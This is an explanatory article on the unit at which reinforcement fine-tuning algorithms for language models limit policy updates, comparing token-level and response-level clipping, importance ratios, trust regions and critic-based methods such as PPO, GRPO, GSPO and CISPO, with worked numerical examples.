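# The unit at which policy updates are limited in reinforcement fine-tuning of language models

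## What a limit on a policy update restricts

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a language model further after it has learned to predict text. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure grades them, and an optimiser changes the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers use it to fit models to human preferences and to improve them at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Most commonly used algorithms also limit how far each update can move the model, because too large an update can reduce reward and make the text less coherent, and further training may not repair the damage.

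Researchers disagree about which unit the limit should apply to. It can be the single token the model wrote, the whole set of probabilities for the next token, the response up to a given point, or the complete response. Some methods instead limit how far the model moves from a fixed earlier version of itself. The disagreement arises because a reward usually attaches to a whole response, while the model produces text one token at a time, and many small changes in token probabilities can add up to a large change in the probability of the response.

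### Generating, scoring and updating

A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model takes the prefix, which is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the prefix, and repeats until it draws an end marker or reaches a maximum length. In reinforcement learning, the rule that assigns probabilities to the next token given the prefix is called a policy. The probability of a full response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given its own prefix. For example, a three-token response with token probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09.

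*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert, describes a training loop that begins with a batch of prompts. The policy generates responses, and a reward model (a second network trained to predict human judgements) or an automatic checker scores them. The trainer turns the scores into advantages, which measure how much better a response or token did than some baseline. The update makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely. A common baseline is the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. If 4 of 16 answers to a mathematics problem are correct and a correct answer earns 1, the baseline is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25. Every token in a response is assigned that response's advantage. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used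 algorithm, calculates advantages this way and also divides them by the spread of the rewards. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from which GRPO was derived, trains an additional network to estimate a separate advantage for each token.

The trainer then takes gradient steps, which are small changes to the weights in the direction the advantages indicate. Lambert says that trainers commonly take one to four steps on each batch before replacing it with new responses. Taking several steps per batch saves time because generation is slow, and its duration depends on the longest responses. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at Alibaba in which each gradient step used 1,024 responses, 16 for each of 64 prompts, with up to 32,768 tokens per response. In some runs, the team generated 8,192 responses at once and split them across eight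 successive steps.

By the eighth update step on the same responses, the model has changed seven times since it generated them. The rollout policy is the model that generated the responses, as the generating software ran it, and the current policy is the model being updated. Most methods limit a policy update by limiting some measure of the distance between these two policies.

### Importance ratios

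Old responses, sampled from the rollout policy, can still provide an estimate of how well the current policy would do if each is weighted by its importance ratio. This ratio is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the rollout policy. A token's importance ratio is the same quotient for that token, given the same prefix, and the response's ratio is the product of its token ratios.

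Suppose the three tokens above now have probabilities 0.55, 0.25 and 0.81, so their ratios are 1.10, 1.25 and 0.90. The response's probability has risen from 0.09 to about 0.111. Its ratio is 1.2375, the product of the three token ratios (1.10 × 1.25 × 0.90). The current policy would generate this response about 24% more often than the old policy.

At the first gradient step on a batch all these ratios ought to equal 1, since nothing has changed yet. In practice they do not, because developers generate text with one program and train with another. The inference engine is built for speed of generation and the training engine for computing gradients, and their numerical shortcuts yield slightly different probabilities from identical weights. Zheng and colleagues separate the two causes of a departure from 1 by factoring the token ratio:

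$$\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}\times\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_t$ is its prefix, $\mu$ is the rollout policy, $\pi$ is the current policy, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy the training engine computes from the weights that generated the response. If the inference engine assigns a token a probability of 0.40, the training engine assigns it 0.44 with the same weights, and later updates raise it to 0.55, then the ratio $\pi(y_t \mid s_t)/\mu(y_t \mid s_t)$ is 1.375, the product of 1.10 from the difference between the engines and 1.25 from learning.

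The engine factor, called training-inference mismatch, is usually tiny but occasionally very large. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model that handles several media as tokens, describes responses in which most tokens differed in probability by about 0.001 between the two engines, but one token had a probability of more than 0.4 in one engine and as little as 0.01 in the other. That token multiplies the ratio of the whole response by about 1/40. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, are especially prone to such jumps because a rounding difference can send a token to a different subnetwork. The learning factor grows with policy lag, the number of updates between generating a response and training on it. Lag comes from reusing batches and from generating and training at the same time on separate machines. In the second case, a long response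 may contain tokens from several versions of the model.

### Total variation and KL divergence

An importance ratio compares two policies only on the text that the model produced. To compare them over all the text they could produce, researchers use a distance between probability distributions, most often total variation or the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, to which the rollout policy gives probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after some prefix, and the current policy 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Total variation (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences, here ½(0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1. It is the amount of probability that has moved, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions, taken under the first of them. From rollout to current policy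 it is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.3}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1}\approx 0.047$$

In the other direction the KL divergence is about 0.040, so the order of the two distributions matters. By Pinsker's inequality, TV never exceeds the square root of half the KL divergence. In this example that bound is 0.154, and the actual TV is 0.1.

TV equals half the average of |importance ratio − 1| when tokens are sampled from the rollout policy. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this relationship to interpret existing algorithms. The three tokens here have ratios of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.5, and half of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 is again 0.1. A program that uses only the sampled token's ratio will therefore measure a deviation of 0.2, 0 or 0.5 for the same change in distribution, depending on which token was sampled.

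Both distances also apply to whole responses. The KL divergence between two policies over complete responses is the sum, over positions, of the expected next-token divergences, so an expected divergence of 0.047 at each of 100 positions gives 4.7 for the response. The TV distance over responses is at most the sum of the expected next-token distances, and it never exceeds 1, however long the response is.

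### What the token-level surrogate leaves out

Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected reward of a policy, $R(y)$ for the reward of a response $y$, and $\rho_t$ for the ratio of its token at position $t$. Reweighting old responses by their full ratios gives the change in expected reward without any approximation:

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R(y)\Big(\prod_t\rho_t-1\Big)\Big]$$

Over thousands of tokens, small deviations compound in the product of per-token ratios, until the ratios of different responses span several orders of magnitude (Han and Hu, 2026, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*). A few responses with huge ratios can then dominate the average, so that a batch of a thousand responses carries only as much information as a few. Most algorithms therefore replace the product with a sum over tokens, called the token-level surrogate objective, which is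 less exact but steadier.

Qi and colleagues prove exactly what this substitution costs. The change in expected reward equals the surrogate minus an error term:

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=L(\pi)-\Delta$$

$$L(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R(y)\sum_t(\rho_t-1)\Big]$$

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R(y)\sum_t(\rho_t-1)\Big(1-\prod_{j>t}\rho_j\Big)\Big]$$

The proof takes one line of algebra. When each term $\rho_t-1$ is multiplied by the ratios of all later tokens and the results are added, neighbouring terms cancel and leave the full product minus 1, which is the exact weight. The surrogate adds the terms $\rho_t-1$ without multiplying them by the later ratios. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) says that the surrogate "sets this suffix correction to one", where the suffix is everything after token $t$. Training code usually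 uses the advantage instead of the reward and $\rho_t$ instead of $\rho_t-1$. Neither change biases the expected gradient of the surrogate.

For two tokens with ratios of 1.2, the true weight of the response is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, while the surrogate gives 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.40. The missing 0.04 is the interaction between the two changes, 0.2 × 0.2, which is small here. The error grows with the number of tokens. For 100 tokens with ratios of 1.01, the true weight is 1.01 to the hundredth power, about 2.70, and the surrogate gives 2.00. Although each ratio is only 1% above 1, the surrogate misses 0.70 of the true increase of 1.70. For 1,000 tokens with the same ratio, the true weight is about 21,000 and the surrogate gives 11. When ratios are below 1, the surrogate can give a negative weight, which is impossible for a real response. For 200 tokens with ratios of 0.99, it gives −1, while the true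 weight is 0.13.

These cases are unfavourable because all the ratios are on the same side of 1. If 50 tokens have a ratio of 1.01 and 50 have a ratio of 0.99, the true weight is 0.995 and the surrogate's is 1.00. However, training tends to move the ratios to the same side, because an advantage shared by all the tokens of a response pushes all their probabilities in one direction.

The same omission appears in the gradient. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) writes out the exact gradient, in which every token of a response is weighted by the product of all the ratios, whereas the surrogate weights each token by its own ratio only. In the 100-token case, every token's weight is 2.70 in the exact gradient and 1.01 in the surrogate. Multiplying each $\rho_t-1$ by the ratios of all earlier tokens gives the same full product, so the missing factor may equally well be the one that describes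 the prefix. Han and Hu explain that a token's ratio corrects for the choice made at a given prefix, but the prefixes still occur as often as the rollout policy produced them. Some proposals for better limits account for the tokens after a given token and others for the tokens before it, and both address this omission.

The surrogate matches the true objective in value and gradient when the two policies are identical, and becomes less accurate as they diverge. A trust region is the neighbourhood of the rollout policy within which the surrogate remains reliable, and updates are limited to keep the new policy inside it. How small that neighbourhood must be depends on bounds for $\Delta$, which grow with response length.

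Two papers from Alibaba's Qwen team reach opposite conclusions from this gap. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that the unit of the objective should match the unit of the reward, so they apply the weighting and the limit to the whole response. The later paper on stabilising training, by an overlapping group, defends the token-level surrogate as a first-order approximation to the response-level objective, which is sound as long as engine differences and policy lag stay small. The algebra supports this defence only under that condition, and a deviation of 1% per token that is small over a sentence becomes large over a 10,000-token chain of reasoning.

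### Four separate choices

Descriptions of an algorithm as "token-level" or "sequence-level" (at the level of the response) often run together decisions that a designer can take independently.

The unit of a limit is whatever the algorithm checks for change before text can influence the update. Algorithms usually enforce the limit by clipping, which removes the incentive to push a ratio further once it has left a set range, or by masking, which gives a token or response zero weight in the update. Even formal definitions of the trust region use different units. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) caps the expected sum of next-token total variation (TV) over a response, whereas Qi and colleagues cap the largest next-token TV after any prefix. For example, one response might have 1,000 tokens with a TV of 0.001 at every position, and another might have a TV of 0.5 at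 one position and no change elsewhere. A cap of 0.01 on the largest value allows the first response and rejects the second. A cap of 0.6 on the sum rejects the first, whose sum is 1, and allows the second, whose sum is 0.5.

The unit of the importance weight determines how much the text that passes the check counts. The weight may be the token's own ratio, the response's ratio or something in between. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) raises the response's ratio to the power of one over its length in tokens, which gives the geometric mean of the token ratios. If each of 100 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the response's ratio is 2.70 but the GSPO weight is 1.01.

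The unit of averaging determines how much each token contributes to the loss. Lambert gives the example of a 5-token response and a 10-token response, in each of which the last token has a loss of 10 and every other token has a loss of 1. Averaging within each response and then across the two gives (2.8 + 1.9)/2 = 2.35, and each token in the short response has twice the influence of a token in the long one. Averaging over all 15 tokens gives 2.2, and every token has equal influence. A third method divides the summed loss of each response by a fixed maximum length. With a maximum of 10, the two responses contribute 1.4 and 1.9. Tokens again have equal influence, and longer responses count for more. The choice of averaging method does not change how far the policy may move from the rollout policy before the limit takes effect.

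The last choice is which model to measure distance from. For a limit on a single update, the obvious reference is the rollout policy, but many systems instead run the old weights through the training engine and measure from the result. A limit measured this way accounts for the learning factor of the ratio but not the engine factor.

Methods combine these choices in different ways. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that weights each token by its own ratio but excludes the whole response from the update if the KL divergence after any prefix exceeds a threshold. MiniRL, the baseline in the Qwen team's stability experiments, weights each token by its ratio to the true rollout policy but clips by its ratio to the recomputed one. Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), from Qi and colleagues, keeps token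 weights and applies the limit to an estimate of the change in the next-token distribution.

| Method | Unit of the limit | Importance weight | Averaging of the loss | Distance measured from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | sampled token | token ratio | mean within each response, then across responses | old weights, usually recomputed in the training engine |
| GSPO | response | length-normalised response ratio | one term per response | old weights, usually recomputed in the training engine |
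| MiniRL | sampled token | token ratio | sum over tokens | old weights, recomputed in the training engine |
| DPPO | next-token distribution | token ratio | sum over tokens | rollout policy |
| Trust Region Masking | response, by its worst prefix | token ratio | sum over tokens, divided by the number of responses including discarded ones | rollout policy |

Importance weighting and averaging also affect training, which complicates any comparison between two named algorithms. In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics problems, with lower numerical precision in the inference engine than in the training engine. They took a single gradient step per batch, so the model's weights were still the ones that had generated the batch and MiniRL's clipping had no effect. MiniRL trained stably. When the team removed the importance weight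 that corrects for the difference between the engines, training collapsed quickly. When they averaged within each response, training stayed stable but reached lower benchmark scores. The limit caused neither result, so an experiment that changes the limit together with the weight or the averaging cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

### Distance from the rollout policy and distance from a reference model

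A limit on a single update resets with every batch. Once the updated model generates new responses, it becomes the rollout policy, and the distance returns to zero apart from engine differences. The limit therefore doesn't cap the total change over many batches. If each batch is allowed to shift a next-token distribution by a TV of 0.01, a hundred batches that shift it in the same direction can move it by 1, which completely replaces the original distribution.

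Another device restrains the run as a whole. The trainer keeps a reference model, typically a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began, and subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence of the current policy from it:

$$r_{\text{total}}=r-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes divergence from the reference model. The divergence is measured from the current policy to the reference model, so it is an average over text that the current policy generates. Trainers estimate it by scoring freshly generated responses under both models. This kind of penalty is softer than a trust region because a large enough reward can outweigh any finite divergence.

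A penalty for diverging from the reference model and a trust region around the rollout policy cannot replace each other. At the start of a run, the current policy and the reference model are the same, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero. The penalty therefore does not keep the first update within the range where the surrogate is reliable. Late in a run, the policy may be far from the reference model while each update remains small and well estimated. Each update would then stay within the trust region, even if the model's behaviour had changed a great deal from that of the reference model.

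Han and Hu point out that the theoretical guarantee for a single trust-region update is improvement over the policy that the inference engine ran. Because of the mismatch between engines, that policy may be worse than the training engine's version, so an update can improve on the inference engine's version and still leave the training engine's version worse than before.

The choice between measuring a single update from the true rollout policy or from the recomputed one is therefore practical, and Qi and colleagues tested it. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a sound algorithm should approach a perfect training score. DPPO did so when it measured distance from the rollout policy. When they changed only the reference, to the recomputed policy, the gap between the engines widened and performance collapsed. They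 estimate that dropping the recomputation also reduces training computation by about a quarter. The comparison used one small model, however, and the Qwen team trained a much larger one steadily with a recomputed anchor. When taking several steps per batch, the team also had to fix which subnetworks each token passes through.

Recent practice has shifted towards limiting each update. Several developers training models for long tasks with tools have dropped the reference penalty. In *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture from a course based on the textbook, Lambert lists among them the makers of GLM-5 and the Kimi models, who instead mask tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the training and inference policies. Lambert attributes the shift to conversations of twenty or more turns, delayed updates and engine mismatch, which make distance from the rollout policy a more pressing cause of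 failure than distance from the reference model.

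## Limiting each sampled token

The most widely used limit applies to the importance ratio of each sampled token. It comes from reinforcement learning for simulated robots and video games, where a policy chooses one action at a time and often receives rewards during the task. Language-model developers adopted it by treating each token as an action.

### From a divergence constraint to a clipped ratio

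Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, limits the divergence between the old and new distributions over the next action, whichever action the policy then takes. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write it as a constrained problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_t\big[\rho_t\hat A_t\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_t\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big]\le\delta$$

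Here $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage at step $t$, and $\delta$ is the largest average divergence that the trainer permits. The theory behind TRPO is stricter because it uses the largest divergence in any state instead of the average. It shows that the true performance is at least the surrogate minus a constant times this largest divergence, so an update that raises this lower bound cannot make the policy worse. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) gives the constant as $4\gamma\max|A|/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the factor that discounts later rewards. With $\gamma=0.99$, the constant is 39,600 times the largest absolute advantage, which would allow only tiny updates. In practice, TRPO caps the average divergence at $\delta$, without the strict guarantee.

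Even the looser cap is expensive to enforce, because each update needs repeated calculations with second derivatives of the divergence. PPO moves the limit into the objective, where an ordinary gradient optimiser can handle it:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ c_t\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad c_t=\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearer endpoint and leaves other ratios unchanged. With the usual $\epsilon$ of 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

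Schulman and colleagues compared the options on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, and the best penalty on KL divergence scored 0.74. Training with no limit scored −0.39, mainly because the policy did far worse than the random one on one task.

### Which tokens lose their gradient

Because PPO's objective takes a minimum, the clip acts on only one side, and the sign of the advantage determines which. For example, a token's ratio might move to 1.3 or 0.7 in the earlier mathematics problem, where correct answers had an advantage of 0.75 and wrong answers had −0.25.

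| Advantage | Token ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 0.975 | 0.900 | 0.900 (clipped) | no gradient |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.525 | 0.600 | 0.525 (unclipped) | pushed up, with weight 0.7 |
| −0.25 | 0.7 | −0.175 | −0.200 | −0.200 (clipped) | no gradient |
| −0.25 | 1.3 | −0.325 | −0.300 | −0.325 (unclipped) | pushed down, with weight 1.3 |

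Once a token's probability has moved more than 20% in the direction that the advantage favours, the clipped term is constant and the token has no gradient. A token that has moved the wrong way keeps its gradient, which pushes it back towards its old probability. When Wang, He and colleagues removed the minimum and clipped on both sides, such tokens lost this correction, and the algorithm performed extremely badly.

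In the last row of the table, the token's weight has no upper limit. A token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 40 enters the update with 40 times its normal weight. Such ratios are unlikely when one program both generates and trains, but a mismatch between separate generation and training engines can produce them.

### Ratios outside the range

Clipping removes a gradient only after a ratio has left the range, and it does not pull the ratio back. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that every ratio equals 1 at the start of a batch, so the first step is the same as it would be without clipping. The size of that step depends on the optimiser and the steepness of the objective, and it can move ratios well past the limit. When they trained a simulated humanoid with PPO, the largest ratios were consistently above $1+\epsilon$,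 although the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed low.

After clipping removes a token's gradient, its ratio can still move further outside the range, because updates for other tokens change the same weights. Wang, He and colleagues proved that a small enough step will have this effect if the gradient from the rest of the batch also moves the clipped ratio outward. This condition held for 25% to 45% of about a million samples from benchmark tasks, depending on the task. On three tasks, more than 30% of the ratios finished outside the range, and the largest ratio exceeded 4 on nearly every task, although the clip's upper limit was 1.2. They proposed reversing the gradient outside the trust region instead of setting it to zero, as PPO does.

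The two teams disagree about how much the clip matters. Engstrom and colleagues attribute most of PPO's advantage over TRPO to details of the code, such as reward scaling and the learning-rate schedule. Wang, He and colleagues kept those details and either widened $\epsilon$ to 0.6 or removed the clip, and training failed on every task. The findings are compatible if the clip restrains the policy without keeping each ratio in range, and works only alongside the other details. Both teams studied small networks, so their percentages may not hold for language models. Ratios can still leave the range in the same two ways, because language models also share weights between tokens and take an unclipped first step.

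### One advantage for the whole response

PPO's advantage estimates come from a critic, a network that predicts future reward. For language models the critic is usually another large model, which trainers must store and update alongside the policy. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the textbook's chapter on these algorithms, counts it as a fourth model beside the policy, the reward model and the frozen reference, and names the saving in memory as one attraction of methods without it. GRPO drops the critic and keeps the clip:

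$$\mathbb{E}\Bigg[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ c_{i,t}\hat A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\Bigg]$$

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

The sum runs over $G$ responses to the same prompt, and $|y_i|$ is the length of response $i$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ and its clipped value $c_{i,t}$ are still computed for each token, but every token in a response shares the same advantage $\hat A_i$. The clip therefore limits the ratio on the same side of 1 for every token of a correct answer, including tokens in any mistaken steps.

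Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* that the ratio in PPO corrects a token-specific advantage for the difference between two policies, whereas in GRPO it alone determines which tokens in a response get stronger updates, because they all share the same advantage. They prove that the GRPO gradient equals that of a weighted log-likelihood, in which the weight is 0 for a clipped token and the token's ratio otherwise.

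To test whether the weight matters, Wang, Liu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B with the usual ratios and again with every ratio fixed at 1. Final accuracy was about the same. With the ratios fixed, the model's next-token probabilities concentrated more slowly on a few choices, and repetition in its text rose less. The Qwen team found that training collapses without importance weights, but their weights served a different purpose. The Qwen run took one step per batch, so its weight corrected only for differences between the two engines. Wang, Liu and colleagues define theirs as the change from the old policy to the current one, and that weight can be unnecessary even when the correction between engines is needed.

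### The case for limiting tokens

The first practical argument for a token-level limit is that it discards little text. In the response described earlier, one token had a probability above 0.4 in one engine and about 0.01 in the other. If that response has 10,000 tokens, a token mask removes only that one, and the other 9,999 still contribute to the update. A limit on the whole response may discard all 10,000, which can waste hours of computation when the response is long and uses tools.

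The limit also takes little compute. The inference engine can record each token's log-probability as it generates the token, and the training engine already computes the same quantity to obtain the gradient. The check subtracts one from the other, exponentiates the difference and compares the result with two constants. It doesn't require a sum over the vocabulary or second derivatives.

Asynchronous training, in which the model generates responses and trains at the same time, adds another reason to limit each token separately. Different tokens in one response can come from different versions of the model. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, note that recomputing the old probabilities exactly would require storing every version. The log-probability recorded during generation already comes from the version that produced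 the token, so a token-level check can compare the token's current probability with that recorded value.

A critic can also make the advantage as local as the limit. Most critic-based methods use generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

$V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction of future reward from prefix $s_t$, $r_t$ is any reward that arrives at step $t$, and $\lambda$ controls how much the advantage estimate depends on later steps. Suppose the only reward comes at the end, $\lambda=0$ and $\gamma=1$. If a token raises the predicted chance of a correct answer from 0.25 to 0.75, its advantage is 0.5. If a later slip lowers the prediction from 0.75 to 0.40, that token's advantage is −0.35, even if the model recovers and answers correctly. The clip then limits the increase in the first token's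 probability and the decrease in the second's, whereas GRPO would push both tokens up equally if the final answer were correct.

Hou and colleagues compared advantages for single tokens with advantages shared across each turn of a conversation with tools. After 400 training steps, the token version scored 66.8% on BeyondAIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, while two turn-level versions scored 62.8% and 60.5%. This supports computing advantages per token, but all the runs were variants of the same token-masked method, so the comparison did not vary the unit of the limit.

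### Changes to the clip

Developers have changed PPO's clip in several ways, each aimed at a different fault.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper bound of the range. A limit on the ratio allows a rare token's probability to rise only slightly in absolute terms. With an upper bound of 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 loses its gradient once it reaches 0.012. Raising the bound to 1.28, for example, moves that point to 0.0128. This lets the model learn faster from useful but unlikely tokens it has sampled, though the allowed increase is still proportional to the old probability.

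CISPO, which the company MiniMax introduced in 2025, addresses the lost gradient itself. It clips the importance weight and then treats the weight as a constant:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\operatorname{sg}\big(\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\big)\,\hat A\,\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The symbol sg (stop-gradient) means the optimiser does not differentiate through the weight. The gradient passes through the logarithm, so every token with a non-zero advantage contributes to the update. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives this two-sided form, while *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of language models that bargain, caps the weight only from above, at 5. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues that found CISPO had the best final performance among recent algorithms.

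CISPO, however, limits the importance weight, not the movement of the policy. If a token with a positive advantage has reached a ratio of 3, PPO gives it no gradient, while CISPO with an upper bound of 1.2 keeps raising the token's probability with a weight of 1.2, no matter how high the ratio goes. Any stability CISPO provides must come from smaller contributions from individual tokens, a small learning rate or frequent new batches.

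Asymmetric importance sampling policy optimisation (ASPO), from Wang, Liu and colleagues, changes the weights of tokens with a positive advantage. Suppose the old policy gave such a token a probability of 0.9 and the current policy gives it 0.1. GRPO weights the token's update by the ratio of the current probability to the old one, here 1/9, even though the token belongs to a successful response and has become much less likely. A token whose probability has risen gets a weight above 1 until it is clipped. Wang, Liu and colleagues say that tokens the model is already confident in therefore gain the most. ASPO uses the reciprocal of the ratio for tokens with a positive advantage, so the token in the example would get a weight of 9. A cap then reduces extreme weights but keeps the gradient. In their tests on mathematics and code, ASPO slowed the concentration of probability on a few tokens and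 scored higher than GRPO-based methods.

The current policy would write the lagging token one-ninth as often at that prefix as the policy that sampled it, so the correct importance weight is 1/9. With the reciprocal, 9, the weighted reward no longer estimates the current policy's expected reward. ASPO is better understood as a rule for which tokens should learn fastest, and the support for it comes from experiments.

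Two-sided masking limits the unbounded case in the last row of the table. Hou and colleagues multiply each token's update by its ratio if the ratio lies inside a set range, and by 0 otherwise, whatever the sign of the advantage. They compute the ratio directly from the probabilities the inference engine recorded. Their ranges, 0.7 to 6 for mathematics with tools and 0.2 to 4 for coding, are far wider than PPO's.

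This mask removes the corrective gradients that PPO's minimum preserves, and removing them was disastrous in the robot experiments. The mask's wide range probably explains much of the difference in results. It leaves ordinary token changes alone and removes mainly the extreme ratios that engine errors and old responses produce, for which the correction would be unreliable.

Hou and colleagues tested the mask on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Standard GRPO, with a raised upper bound like DAPO's, collapsed after about 160 steps, and its last valid score on BeyondAIME was 54.8%. GRPO with the new mask trained stably and reached 70.8%. A PPO-style method with a critic but without the mask collapsed after about 90 steps, even though its clip had removed almost no tokens. The new mask changed both the range and the policy from which the ratio is measured, so either change could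 explain the 16-point gain. The result shows that a better token limit can prevent collapse, but the team did not compare it with a response-level limit, so they did not establish whether the token is the best unit.

### The return of critics

In December 2025, Qwen's Zheng and colleagues excluded critic-based methods from their analysis because they had found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to obtain reliable critics in a general and scalable way. Other developers have since returned to critic-based methods. Hou and colleagues' single-rollout asynchronous optimisation (SAO) combines the two-sided token mask with a critic. Z.ai used SAO to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

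Long tasks are the main reason for the change. GRPO cannot calculate an advantage until every response in a group is finished, so a quick attempt goes out of date before the slowest one ends. A critic can evaluate each attempt as soon as it ends. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, adds that Z.ai had divided GLM-5.2's long attempts into pieces, which made a group average hard to calculate. Its successor, GLM-5.3, also uses SAO, according to SiliconANGLE and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The makers of the Kimi models and the earlier GLM-5 also mask individual tokens, as described above.

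SAO's critic needs careful training. Hou and colleagues train it on a large set of examples before reinforcement learning begins, update it twice for every policy update, and freeze its attention layers, which had produced unstable gradients. With this critic, SAO scored 74.8% on BeyondAIME, compared with 70.8% for masked GRPO. With only one critic update per batch, the score fell to 69.8%, which suggests that a poorly trained critic can be worse than none. Replacing the critic with a running average of past rewards gave 55.3%. *Li$^{2}$SAO* (2026) treats the critic's errors early in training as the central problem, and *EasyPPO* (2026) is another attempt to stabilise critics.

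In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the critic across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO used the same two-sided token mask, which allowed ratios from 0.5 to 5, so they differed in how they estimated advantages but not in how they limited updates. PPO generally did better with small batches, because the critic reduces noise in the gradient, and GRPO caught up as the batches grew. On mathematics, GRPO matched PPO at 1,024 responses per batch when PPO relied moderately on the critic's predictions, and at 256 when it relied on them lightly. On longer tasks in a computer terminal, PPO still led at 512 responses per batch, and the two were level at 2,048.

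These results fit Z.ai's choice, since the SAO experiments used batches of 128 long responses. They may overstate the critic's benefit somewhat, because Wei and colleagues gave the critic information hidden from the policy, such as reference answers, and ran each terminal setting only once. A critic can assign better advantages to tokens, but the mask still allows the same total change in a response.

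### When permitted changes multiply

To derive their first-order defence of token-level training, Zheng and colleagues write each token's ratio as $1+\delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is a small deviation, and expand the ratio of the response:

$$\prod_t(1+\delta_t)=1+\sum_t\delta_t+\sum_{i<j}\delta_i\delta_j+\cdots$$

If the deviations are small enough, products of two or more of them can be dropped. The gradient of the remaining sum, multiplied by the reward, is exactly the gradient of the token-level surrogate. A reward for the whole response therefore does not by itself make a token-level objective unsound, which answers the GSPO paper's main objection. Clipping helps keep the approximation valid, and in the Qwen experiments it became necessary once the team split a batch across several updates.

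The expansion also shows how small the deviations must be for the first-order term to dominate the second-order term. If $n$ tokens all have the same deviation $\delta$, the first-order term is $n\delta$ and the second-order term is $n(n-1)\delta^2/2$, which is $(n-1)\delta/2$ times as large. To keep the second-order term below a tenth of the first-order term in a 1,000-token response, $\delta$ must be below about 0.0002. PPO's clip allows deviations a thousand times as large.

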